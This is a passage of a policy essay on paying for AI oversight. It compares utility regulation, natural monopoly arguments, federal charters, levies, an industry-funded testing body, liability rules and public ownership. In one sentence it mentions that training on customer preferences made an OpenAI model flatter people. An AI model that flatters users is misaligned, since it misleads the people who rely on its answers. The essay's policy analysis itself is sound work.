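Two of their other suggestions could interfere with oversight. They want companies to provide a reliable service, since a business that has built its products on one model may find it hard to switch. They cite the example of OpenAI, which they say withdrew access to an early version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that it would create misinformation. A strict duty to keep serving customers could prevent a provider from acting on that sort of worry. The law would need a safety exception, and someone to check that the provider wasn't using it to drop inconvenient customers.

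They also want equal access. A provider may have good reason to let a hospital's security team use hacking tools that it refuses to an anonymous customer. The Federal Power Act, which Vipra and Korinek cite as a precedent, bans only "undue" preferences and "unreasonable" differences, so it can allow distinctions like this. A similar law for AI would have to specify which safety reasons justify unequal access, or a provider could invent one to keep a competitor away from its best model.

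*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, published in July 2025 by the American socialist magazine Jacobin, starts from the dangers of AI and its threat to jobs. It cites a report in which OpenAI said some of its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The article compares foundation models with electrical infrastructure and also calls for a public jobs programme for displaced workers.

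The danger of AI and its resemblance to electricity are separate reasons to regulate it. If AI models are costly to build and hard for customers to avoid, as power lines are, that is a reason to control prices. Any ability to help someone make a biological weapon would be a reason to control safety, whether or not the company has a monopoly. The United States regulates safety and prices separately for nuclear power, with one safety regulator for all reactors, whether or not a commission sets their prices.

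### Jayapal's federal charter

On 1 October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from Washington state, proposed requiring every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a system of constant federal oversight, strict safety rules and separation of businesses. Jayapal modelled the system on the charters that national banks need.

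Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, and every company would need new approval after ten years. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and they would have to stay out of search, social media, banking and several other businesses.

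High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and the board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the plan would also give the government control of a kill switch and the power to revoke a company's charter for especially serious harm.

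Jayapal and Common Dreams have both called the plan a bill, but in late November it was still a framework that she had not introduced in Congress. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains a model for its own use would need a charter. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed legislative restrictions on the industry.

The charter would license companies to enter the market but would not protect them from competition, just as thousands of chartered banks compete with one another. Mandatory testing could still relieve some of the pressure on a careful company, because its rivals would also have to pass the government's tests before releasing a high-risk system in the United States. However, a company that prepared more slowly than its rivals could lose customers to them.

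The framework also covers funding in more detail than the other proposals do. Charter fees would pay for the new authority, which would manage the government's tests. The companies would pay for their own safety officers and compliance work. No regulator would set their prices or guarantee that customers covered these costs, so a company with little room to raise prices would have to pay the costs out of its profits.

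Giving Congress the decision on large companies creates a risk of corruption. FirstEnergy used bribery in Ohio to win a subsidy. Under Jayapal's plan, an AI company would need Congress's permission to operate at all, and would have to renew it every ten years.

### The tools side by side

The table shows the main tools in seven of the proposals. A dash means that a tool is not one of the proposal's main tools. *After the AI Crash* also recommends "utility-style regulation", which could include several of the other tools.

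| Proposal | Part of the industry | Price-setting | Equal access | Separation of business lines | Duty to serve | Entry licence | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Concentrated layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | In 2023 draft only | – |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *How to Regulate the Cloud* | Cloud | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Critical-infrastructure status |
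| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *AI Neutrality* | Models | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *After the AI Crash* | Cloud and wider AI market | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Vipra and Korinek | Leading models | If a monopolist overcharges | Yes | Yes | Reliability rules | Possibly | Yes |
| Lawrence | Models and applications | – | Standard interfaces | – | – | – | – |
| Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office | All AI companies | Ban on surveillance pricing only | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

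Jayapal's ban on surveillance pricing would stop a company from using personal data to charge different customers different prices, but the company could still choose how much to charge overall.

Separation of business lines and equal access are the most common tools in the table. If a legislature later adopted regulated prices, separation would change how they worked. A model company that could not own data centres would rent its computers, and it would probably earn no return on the rent, as with reviewers' wages. That would weaken its bias towards spending on monitoring hardware. The company's rate base would consist mostly of its models, if the commission counted them as investments.

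### Oversight and the customer's bill

None of these proposals appears to let an AI provider recover the cost of oversight through regulated prices. Narechania and Sitaraman propose price regulation but do not tie it to safety spending. Jayapal proposes extensive oversight but does not regulate general price levels. Vipra and Korinek include both price caps and safety standards. A legislature could link the two by directing the regulator to count approved oversight as a cost and return any unspent money to customers.

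Even then, customers could avoid paying for oversight by switching to a cheaper competitor, much as long-distance callers switched to MCI when it undercut AT&T. The regulator could make every company pay for the same oversight, but the funding would then depend on a common rule rather than a monopoly. Preserving a monopoly would require the law to keep competitors out, and most of these authors want utility law to prevent that kind of exclusion.

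## Could an AI provider be sheltered from rivals?

An electricity company needs little protection from rivals, because a second set of wires would rarely pay for itself. Frontier AI doesn't seem to work this way at present. Several companies compete to have the best model, and others offer slightly less capable models at much lower prices. A government that wanted one sheltered provider would therefore have to create the monopoly as well as regulate it, by shutting out those competitors, including foreign companies and anyone who publishes a model for others to run.

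### The formal test

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two, however the two divide the output:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Here C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q1 and Q2 are the quantities the two firms would produce. Economists call costs with this property subadditive.

Suppose an AI provider spends $1 billion to train a model and 0.1 cents to answer each query, and customers send a trillion queries a year. One provider can answer them all for $2 billion. Two providers, each with its own model, would spend $3 billion between them. The extra $1 billion is for training the second model, and it is the same however they split the queries.

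A high training cost does not by itself make AI a natural monopoly, though. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is full, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. Similarly, suppose customers send 10 trillion queries, and any provider that answers more than 5 trillion pays an extra 0.15 cents for each query beyond that because its data centres become harder to manage. One provider would then spend $13.5 billion, while two that split the queries equally would spend $12 billion in total.

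The test also ignores differences between products. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, McNish (2026) points out that almost all software passes it, since a program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Yet no video game takes over the whole market, because players want variety.

### The case that frontier AI passes

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost per query falls as a provider answers more of them. He also described how the first company in a market gains a growing advantage. It collects data from its customers before anyone else can and uses the data to improve its product, which attracts more customers, so a rival that starts a year later may never catch up.

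Narechania conceded that duplicating software wastes less than duplicating a power grid, because software costs much less to develop, and that some markets can support several products, such as one song recommender that matches musical styles and another that matches lyrics.

Vipra and Korinek added that newcomers would struggle to get the resources to build a leading model. Advanced chips were scarce, and a few companies controlled their supply. A newcomer would have to hire some of its engineers from the leaders, and pay them extra to join a company that was behind. Large technology companies held much of the best data. Leaders had also begun to keep their methods secret, as OpenAI did with the size and design of GPT-4. Market power aside, Vipra and Korinek thought a single producer would be most efficient, because several companies training large models for the same tasks duplicate costs.

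*Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* summarises a later argument of theirs about companies that use their own models to do AI research. The company with the best model would make the fastest progress on the next one, so its lead would keep growing until it had a large monopoly.

The research organisation RAND examined the same question in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). It set out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how companies produce AI models, and applied them to the market at the time. Goldstein and Salib object that such studies came before two important changes: a new way of training and the arrival of cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

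### The case that it fails

Goldstein and Salib accept that training a world-leading model is enormously expensive, but they argue that training a nearly equal one about six months later is cheap. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time.

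Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why followers should keep catching up. First, better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability about every eight months, according to researchers at Epoch AI. Second, each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power than the last, so a company that settles for a slightly worse model saves a great deal of money. They compare this to a railway age in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that the first railway would not have kept its monopoly for long.

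Reinforcement learning, the new way of training, weakens the argument about user data. A model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is easy to check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. For this, a company needs good problems and realistic simulated environments more than it needs customers. Too much training on customers' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found when such training made one of its models flatter people. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models had to learn a trade, such as an electrician's, by guiding a person through real jobs. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek had already called the advantage from users relatively minor.

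Finally, AI models differ, and a business can pay for two. One may write better code and another may solve more mathematical problems, and some customers prefer one model's conversational style.

### What the market shows

Changes in which AI company leads support Goldstein and Salib's position. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader. By October 2024, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular tests. Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly claim to have had the world's best model at some point in the past two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google even though Google had invented the basic design of today's language models and had far more money.

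Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with its o3 model, and $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. This is weaker evidence, because a monopolist whose costs were falling might also cut its prices, and a company may sell below cost for a while to win customers. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money, although they attribute this to investment in research and growth.

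The six-month figure is open to doubt. If costs halve every eight months, matching a leading model six months later still costs about 60 per cent of the original price. The rest of the saving has to come from accepting a slightly worse model or learning from the leader's work. DeepSeek's V3 appeared about 21 months after GPT-4, so comparing their costs doesn't show how cheaply a company can match a six-month-old model. The $5 million figure also leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

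Rising training costs are the best evidence for the other side. Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown 3.1-fold a year for 15 years, and put the most expensive model then known, Google DeepMind's Gemini, at $630 million. Scott Alexander guessed that GPT-6 would cost at least 40 times as much.

If both trends continue, matching the leader's model a year later will remain cheap compared with leading but become expensive in absolute terms. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million to match in a year, when the leader would be spending $3.1 billion. The follower would spend about a ninth as much as the leader, but its bill would also grow by a factor of 3.1 a year, to $1.1 billion the next year and $3.4 billion the year after. Fewer companies could afford that, and even fewer would give the resulting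 model away.

Whether the leaders can stay in business depends on how fast the market grows. Suppose customers pay $8 billion a year more than it costs to answer their queries, and a leading model costs $1 billion a year to train. The market can then support up to eight leading providers. If this surplus doubles every year while training costs grow by a factor of 3.1, the maximum falls to five after the first year, three after the second, two after the third and one after the fourth. If the surplus also grows by a factor of 3.1 a year, the maximum stays at eight.

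Goldstein and Salib rely on this comparison between costs and demand. They cite a speculative $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion to answer queries, and more than $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On these figures, two companies that divided OpenAI's customers between them would together spend $7 billion instead of $6 billion. One company would still be cheaper, so the market passes the formal test for a natural monopoly, despite the essay's title. But the figures do show that the waste is small and that a second company could survive.

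McNish's own test is more useful here because it is meant to decide whether to regulate. He would treat a service as a natural monopoly only if its economies of scale never run out, its product differs little from its rivals' products, and it can be separated from the rest of the company. It must also have looked like a natural monopoly for long enough to be sure, and regulating it must serve a compelling social purpose. AI safety could be that purpose, but frontier AI would currently fail the test because leading models differ and none has stayed ahead for long.

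Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will restrain the leading AI companies. Companies that want to run open models at scale often depend on the big cloud providers, which sell their own models. Publishers can also attach conditions, as Meta did when its Llama 3.1 licence required its approval for applications with more than 700 million users. A publisher that gives models away for commercial reasons can stop when those reasons change, although the models it has already released would remain available.

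The biggest threat to Goldstein and Salib's view is the feedback loop in AI research, which their three arguments do not address. Followers can keep up cheaply only if the leader's methods spread faster than the leader improves them. If a company used its best model to do most of its research and kept that model to itself, followers could fall further behind every year.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, however, competition could severely limit oversight. They describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profits to about 1 per cent of revenue, or $100 billion. A company that spent another 1 per cent of its revenue on oversight, while its rivals did not, would lose its entire profit. Even a company with a six-month lead has little time for oversight, because spending two months testing its next model uses up a third of that lead.

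### Creating the monopoly by law

Since the market is unlikely to produce a lasting monopoly soon, a legislature would have to create one. It could ban training or selling frontier models without a licence and then issue only one licence. Licensing the four current leaders would be much easier, but they would still race one another.

The law would first have to deal with the companies that did not get the licence. Some of the leading companies are worth more than half a trillion dollars, according to Goldstein and Salib. If the licensed provider bought a rival for $500 billion and the commission put the whole price into the rate base, a 9 per cent return would cost customers $45 billion a year, 45 times the budget for human reviewers in the earlier example. If the commission excluded most of the price, the provider's shareholders would have little reason to buy. A merger by share exchange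 would avoid the cash payment but need an exemption from antitrust law. Closing the other companies down would probably lead to years of litigation over compensation.

The legislature would also have to define a frontier model. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to write, but it goes out of date as training methods improve. If the threshold covers models that cost $100 million to train this year, a company could train an equally capable model for about $35 million next year and $4.4 million in three years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would gradually bring universities and small companies under the law. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, but the regulator would have to test every model to apply it.

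Enforcement would be easiest in chips and cloud computing, where the industry is already concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that a government worried about dangerous uses of AI could make cloud companies screen their customers, or require a licence to use cloud or model services. The same controls could stop an unlicensed company from renting enough computers to train a competing model. The concentration they want to reduce would help protect a monopoly in models. Chip and cloud suppliers could also charge the monopoly more, and a commission that regulated only the AI provider would let it pass the higher cost on to customers.

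### Where customers would escape

A government would find it harder to exclude foreign providers. It can order app stores, payment companies and domestic cloud companies not to deal with them, and it can inspect large businesses, which have reputations to protect. But it has much less control over an individual who uses a foreign website, or a multinational whose overseas office does the work. Domestic businesses would also complain that their foreign competitors had cheaper AI.

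Open-weight models would be harder still to keep out, because they are files that people can copy. Websites that host them could remove them, but people who had already downloaded copies could keep using and sharing them. A ban on new releases would work better over time, as the old models fell behind, but only if other countries also stopped releasing new ones. DeepSeek and Qwen, two of the suppliers that Goldstein and Salib name, are Chinese.

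A business would weigh the money saved by illegally running an open-weight model against the chance of being caught. Suppose it pays the licensed provider $1 million a year and could run an open-weight model for $600,000. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $4 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the $400,000 saving. As open-weight models became cheaper, the government would have to inspect more businesses or raise the fine.

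Each customer who left would also make the monopoly more expensive for the rest. If 100 million customers share an oversight budget of $1 billion, each pays $10 a year. If 40 million leave, the others pay about $16.70, which gives more of them a reason to leave. AT&T faced this problem once MCI could undercut its long-distance prices, but MCI needed the regulator's permission and a connection to AT&T's local lines, while someone running a model on a private computer needs neither.

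Some of these restrictions may be worth having for safety reasons. Vipra and Korinek warn that malicious people could abuse open models, and a government might ban the publication of a model that helps to make weapons. But protecting a monopoly requires a much wider ban. The law would also have to forbid harmless models, such as a cheap one that writes good business letters, because they can take customers from the licensed provider.

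### Whether slower innovation is a cost

Goldstein and Salib think that keeping competitors out would be a mistake even if the law could do it. A commission that regulates a monopoly's price and quality has to decide, directly or indirectly, which improvements are worth paying for. They suspect that a government would choose badly, but their main objection is that "everyone is bad at forecasting the trajectory of AI", including the leading researchers, who disagree deeply about what to try next. The only way to find out what works is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

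Recent history supports Goldstein and Salib. A government choosing an AI monopoly in 2017 would probably have chosen Google, and OpenAI and Anthropic might never have had the chance to overtake it. Goldstein and Salib also draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 and argue that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to need new ideas but not so much that they can't profit from them. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may be close to that point, since a leader earns high profits for a few months before competition erodes them.

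The objection also applies to oversight. Nobody knows which methods of finding dangerous faults will work best, and a single provider might try fewer of them than several would. A commission could reduce this problem by paying competing outside teams to examine the provider's models.

People who want AI to advance more slowly can reply that the slower innovation Goldstein and Salib hold against regulated monopoly is a benefit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who fears losing control of AI that improves itself, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In a footnote, Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to the argument that slower progress would give society time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they treat it as separate from the question of market power. Their case against regulated monopoly therefore assumes that faster innovation is good on balance.

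Vipra and Korinek offer some support for the reply. A monopolist usually sells less than a competitive industry would, and they note that this can be good if the product harms other people.

But a *regulated* monopoly might not slow AI down in the right way. A utility commission normally tries to lower prices, which encourages people to use more of the service. A generous allowed return would also reward the provider for building more data centres. If the provider were also as slow as Bell to adopt inventions, it would be slow to try new ideas but quick to train larger models, which may be the main danger. To slow the provider down reliably, the commission would need the power to refuse a training run, much as the FCC could refuse a new interstate telephone line. A government could also give a regulator that power over several competing companies.

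Slowing one country's provider would also do little if foreign companies kept going, since they might catch up and then set the pace of development with less oversight.

One kind of evidence that could help decide between Goldstein and Salib and those who want slower progress is how long evaluators take to find serious faults. If they find most of them in the first few weeks of testing, a much slower pace would add little safety. If they are still finding serious faults after six months, companies that replace their models every few months are moving too fast for their evaluators. Companies could collect this evidence now by continuing to test a model after its release and publishing the date they found each fault.

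Researchers could also study whether companies use a lead to be careful, by comparing how long a company tested its models when it was far ahead and when a rival was close behind. Newer models may need more testing anyway, so the comparison would have to account for that. If companies did not test for longer when they were far ahead, shelter from competition would be unlikely to improve oversight unless a rule required it.

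If the gap between leaders and followers grows to several years because the leaders use their own models to do research, a monopoly may form without legal protection, and Goldstein and Salib's advice to do nothing for now would become much riskier. If the gap stays at around six months, maintaining a legal monopoly would mean keeping customers from using rival models that are nearly as good and often free. McNish would wait several years before deciding that a monopoly is natural, since earlier fears about companies such as Microsoft faded as competitors appeared, but Amodei does not want governments to wait for harm before acting.

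## Can AI oversight be paid for without a monopoly?

A government could make all AI providers pay for oversight while still letting them compete. It could impose a duty on each provider to do the work itself, or a levy on each provider to fund outside evaluators. Either would stop a provider from gaining on its rivals by cutting oversight, as long as the law covers all of them and is enforced.

### Two providers and one oversight cost

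Suppose two AI providers each have 50 million customers, and each customer pays $200 a year. Serving a customer costs $170 a year, and each provider also spends $1 billion a year on oversight, or $20 per customer. Each provider makes a profit of $500 million a year.

One provider then drops its oversight and lowers its price to $190, and 20 million of its rival's customers switch. Its profit rises to $1.4 billion, while the careful provider loses $100 million. If the careful provider drops its oversight too, and the two compete until the price reaches $180, each again has 50 million customers and a profit of $500 million, but neither is checking its models.

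A duty prevents this if the expected penalty exceeds the $900 million a provider could gain by cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must exceed $1.8 billion. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed $9 billion, nearly a year's revenue. The inspectors also have to recognise poor work, because a provider can satisfy a badly written duty by hiring cheap evaluators who find very little.

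A levy removes that temptation, because the provider owes the $1 billion no matter how good the evaluators are. The provider can still obstruct the evaluators or ignore their findings, so the law would have to give them access to the models and give someone the power to act on what they find.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a duty of this kind. According to Coin Insider, he would require outside audits of every model above a computing-power threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A federal agency could block a model that failed.

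A common rule deals less well with delay, because a provider that tests for 60 days when the rule requires only 30 still gives its rivals a month's head start.

### Small companies and foreign ones

A fixed cost is hardest on small companies. Suppose a third provider enters the market with a million customers and $200 million in revenue. If its model is as capable as the others, testing it properly may also cost $1 billion, five times its revenue.

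A levy on revenue could spread the cost. Testing all three models would cost $3 billion, just under 15 per cent of the three companies' combined revenue. The newcomer would pay about $30 million and the two larger companies about $1.5 billion each. The two larger companies would object, with some reason, to paying for a competitor's tests.

A legislature could exempt small companies instead, but some of them may have dangerous models. The exemption may also cover fewer companies over time if the threshold for frontier models is fixed and ordinary models begin to cross it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) therefore proposes regulating the leading companies as a whole instead of individual models.

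A foreign provider with the same costs but no oversight could undercut domestic providers by charging $180 and still make the same $10 profit per customer. To prevent this, the government could apply the levy to everything sold in the country, wherever the provider is based, much as it taxes imported goods. This wouldn't work for open-weight models that people download for free, because there is no revenue to levy.

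Charging for computing power or electricity would reach some of those users. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) want data-centre developers to make minimum yearly payments for each megawatt-hour they use, to cover their effect on local infrastructure. A similar charge for oversight would reach a business that ran a free model in a domestic data centre. It would also apply to a lot of harmless computing, and it would miss models running on private computers or abroad.

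### The universal service levy

American telephone companies already pay a levy that partly replaced the Bell System's subsidy from long-distance calls, which MCI had undercut. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC to support universal service openly and required every interstate carrier to contribute on an "equitable and nondiscriminatory basis".

The FCC sets the levy every quarter as a percentage of the carriers' revenue from interstate and international calls and similar services. Carriers usually add it to their customers' bills. A non-profit company collects the money and pays it out to support rural networks, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural health care. Carriers that would owe less than $10,000 a year are generally exempt.

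A caller can't avoid the levy by switching carriers, since both have to pay it, so the levy could survive competition when the old subsidy could not. But customers could switch to services that the levy didn't cover. As they replaced telephone calls with broadband internet services, the revenue subject to the levy shrank, and the rate rose from about 6 per cent in 2000 to more than 35 per cent in 2025. A fund that needs $8 billion a year has to charge 10 per cent if the revenue subject to the levy is $80 billion, but 32 per cent if it is $25 billion.

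An AI levy that covered only chatbot subscriptions could have the same problem if customers began getting AI as a free part of their office software. The legislature would need to let the regulator extend the levy to new products. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Congress had unlawfully handed its taxing power to the FCC, holding that the 1996 Act gave the agency enough guidance about how much to raise and what to spend it on. An AI law would need to give similar guidance.

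### Why the gas industry's surcharge ended

The Gas Research Institute (GRI) lost a similar source of money. The American gas industry set it up in 1976, during a national shortage, to organise research whose benefits no single company could capture. From 1978 to 1992, interstate pipelines that belonged to GRI added a uniform surcharge to each unit of gas they carried and passed the money to GRI. The surcharge cost the pipelines nothing because their customers paid it on top of the regulated price, according to *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), a proposal by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the pipelines.

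In the late 1980s, customers with other choices began to demand discounts. Suppose a pipeline's full price was $1 plus a 2-cent surcharge, and a factory that could burn oil would pay only 95 cents. The pipeline might still want the business at 95 cents, but it owed GRI a fixed share of the institute's budget whether or not it collected the surcharge, so its shareholders had to make up the difference. Two pipelines, ANR and United Gas, resigned from GRI for this reason, and the institute feared that more would follow.

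A 1993 settlement let pipelines drop the surcharge first when they gave a discount, and pass on only what they collected. This kept the pipelines from losing money, but it shifted more of the cost to customers who couldn't get a discount and made GRI's income less stable. William Hogan, a professor who sat on GRI's board, told FERC that voluntary funding would fail because companies would benefit from the research whether or not they contributed.

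In 1997 FERC proposed a surcharge that no interstate pipeline could discount or avoid, even by leaving GRI. It would have paid for "core" research with widely shared benefits, such as work on safety and the environment. Commissioner Donald Santa supported opening the question but called the charge a "tax". He asked why gas customers should have to pay it in a competitive market when the electricity industry's research institute had never had such a surcharge.

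Opposition forced a compromise. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) reports that the industry's contribution was to fall from $164 million in 1998 to $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004. After that, all funding would be voluntary. In 2004, GRI's successor asked for a new surcharge to raise $48 million a year. Gas producers, fertiliser makers and state consumer advocates opposed it. FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) rejected the request, mainly because the earlier settlement ruled it out.

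Competition weakened GRI's surcharge because pipelines could resign and rival fuels carried no surcharge. FERC's 1997 plan would have dealt with the resignations but not the rival fuels. A regulator could have enforced the plan on every interstate pipeline, but politics stopped it. By then the shortage that had justified the research was long over, and many of the customers who paid for it no longer wanted to.

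FERC argued in 2004 that it should not force the industry and its customers to buy research for their own benefit. That argument is reasonable for research on better furnaces. It is much weaker for AI oversight, which protects outsiders who would have no say if the industry and its customers agreed to stop paying. A federal court had told FERC in 1989 to consider whether GRI's research would benefit the customers who funded it. A law creating an AI levy should therefore state explicitly that the money is also for protecting outsiders.

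### A regulator that the industry pays for

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees.

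Under Hassabis's plan, AI companies would at first voluntarily share their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The testing body would have a board with an independent majority and would test for cyber, biological, deception and other risks, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. It could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)).

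The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA three days after Hassabis published his. Amodei wants the government to have more authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan, which would start as voluntary, with Amodei's proposed federal agency, which could block releases from the agency's first day.

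The voluntary stage has the same weakness as GRI. A company can leave when membership becomes expensive, and it is most likely to leave when the tests are about to delay an important model. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would carry prestige, which may attract companies that want to look serious but seems unlikely to keep a company that expects to fail the tests.

Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* criticises the plan because the companies would fund the body and help develop its first tests, and the body would write independent tests only "eventually". It notes that FINRA collected $958.8 million in regulatory fees from its members in 2024. It also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch's finding that FINRA sanctioned only 18 investment bankers from 2008 to 2013, and none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. The article calls for public funding, independent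 tests from the start, and a threshold set by law or public rulemaking.

Independent tests seem more important than the source of the money. Nuclear operators pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget in compulsory fees, but they can't withhold the fees when an inspector displeases them. With public funding, a company can lobby Congress to cut a regulator's budget. Mark, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor who proposed a similar oversight body, points out that industry fees would also let such a body match the salaries AI companies pay. But he would give every member company a seat on the board, which would make it easier for the companies to capture the body.

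Even a good testing body would pay for only part of AI oversight. Hassabis wants leading companies to be "encouraged" to provide enough resources for safety and security research (Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*). A company that could pass the tests cheaply would still be free to cut spending on any safety work the tests didn't cover.

### Making companies pay for harm

The law could also leave oversight to the companies and charge them for the damage their models do. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains one version in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview. Ordinary damages compensate the victim, but they can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than it could pay. Weil would therefore let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that the company had also risked a much larger one.

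Suppose a model had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the model also had one chance in ten of causing a smaller, related accident, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. Before releasing the model, the company would then expect to pay $1 billion for the larger risk, so it would gain by spending up to that amount to remove the risk.

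This approach doesn't require a regulator to know which precautions work. Weil thinks the companies have most of the relevant expertise, so they should choose the precautions. He accepts that juries would estimate the risks badly, but argues that this matters little if their errors are not biased in one direction.

Liability does less to relieve the pressure of competition, because a company that skimps on oversight saves money now and pays only if something goes wrong, by which time it may be bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would make that company pay sooner, through its premiums. But Weil believes that current policies stop at about $10 billion, and insurers have little experience of AI disasters on which to base premiums. His plan would also require a change in American law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness.

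Ball would use liability in almost the opposite way. A company that submitted to inspection by a government-approved private inspector would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This would give the company a reason to pay for inspection, but less reason to look for dangers the inspector had missed. Ball would let several inspectors compete, with safeguards against a race to be the least demanding.

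Capital requirements, an idea from banking, would make an AI company hold money in case of an accident. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. An AI provider could similarly be required to keep a reserve that grows with the chance that its models will act against people's intentions.

The incentive might be small. Suppose a provider with $10 billion in revenue has to reserve 25 per cent of it for a model that evaluators can't vouch for, but only 5 per cent for one that they can. Better oversight would reduce the reserve from $2.5 billion to $500 million. If investors require a return of 7 per cent and the reserve earns 4 per cent in government bonds, the smaller reserve saves the company $60 million a year, which is too little to justify spending $1 billion on oversight.

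The reserve requirement would matter more to a company that struggled to raise the money. The reserve could also pay victims if the company was liable to them. But a bank's losses on bad loans automatically reduce its own capital, whereas the harm from an AI model may fall entirely on other people. To set the reserve, a regulator would also have to measure the risk, which evaluators can't yet do reliably.

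### Public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half the stock of leading AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that a fund worth about $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay Americans a 5 per cent annual dividend, or more than $1,000 per person. A seven-member commission could use its votes to block harmful decisions.

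An investor who owned shares in competing companies would have less reason to want them to race. In the earlier example, the provider that dropped its oversight gained $900 million while its rival lost $600 million. A fund that owned half of both would gain only $150 million, compared with $450 million if it owned half of just the provider that dropped oversight. The fund would still gain, and the managers and other shareholders would have the same incentives as before.

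The dividend also gives voters a financial stake in AI profits. This should matter little for everyday oversight, because spending an extra $1 billion on it would cost the fund $500 million, or about $1.50 per American. Withdrawing the industry's most profitable models would cost the fund much more, and the commission might hesitate to do that shortly before an election.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026. They want the government to take over the two companies if investors abandon them, run their research like a national laboratory and operate their computing like a public electricity or water utility. Congress would oversee the work, and the government could limit training based on its costs and benefits to the public.

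Taxpayers could then fund oversight whether or not it helped sell the product. But the government would be overseeing itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split those jobs in 1974, and a public AI laboratory would similarly need to be separate from its regulator. The laboratory would also have competitors. Schneier and Sanders expect the companies to struggle partly because others give away models that are only a few months behind, and those models would still be available after a takeover.

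### Four questions for each arrangement

The table compares these arrangements with the regulated monopoly. "Cheaper rival" means one that does less oversight.

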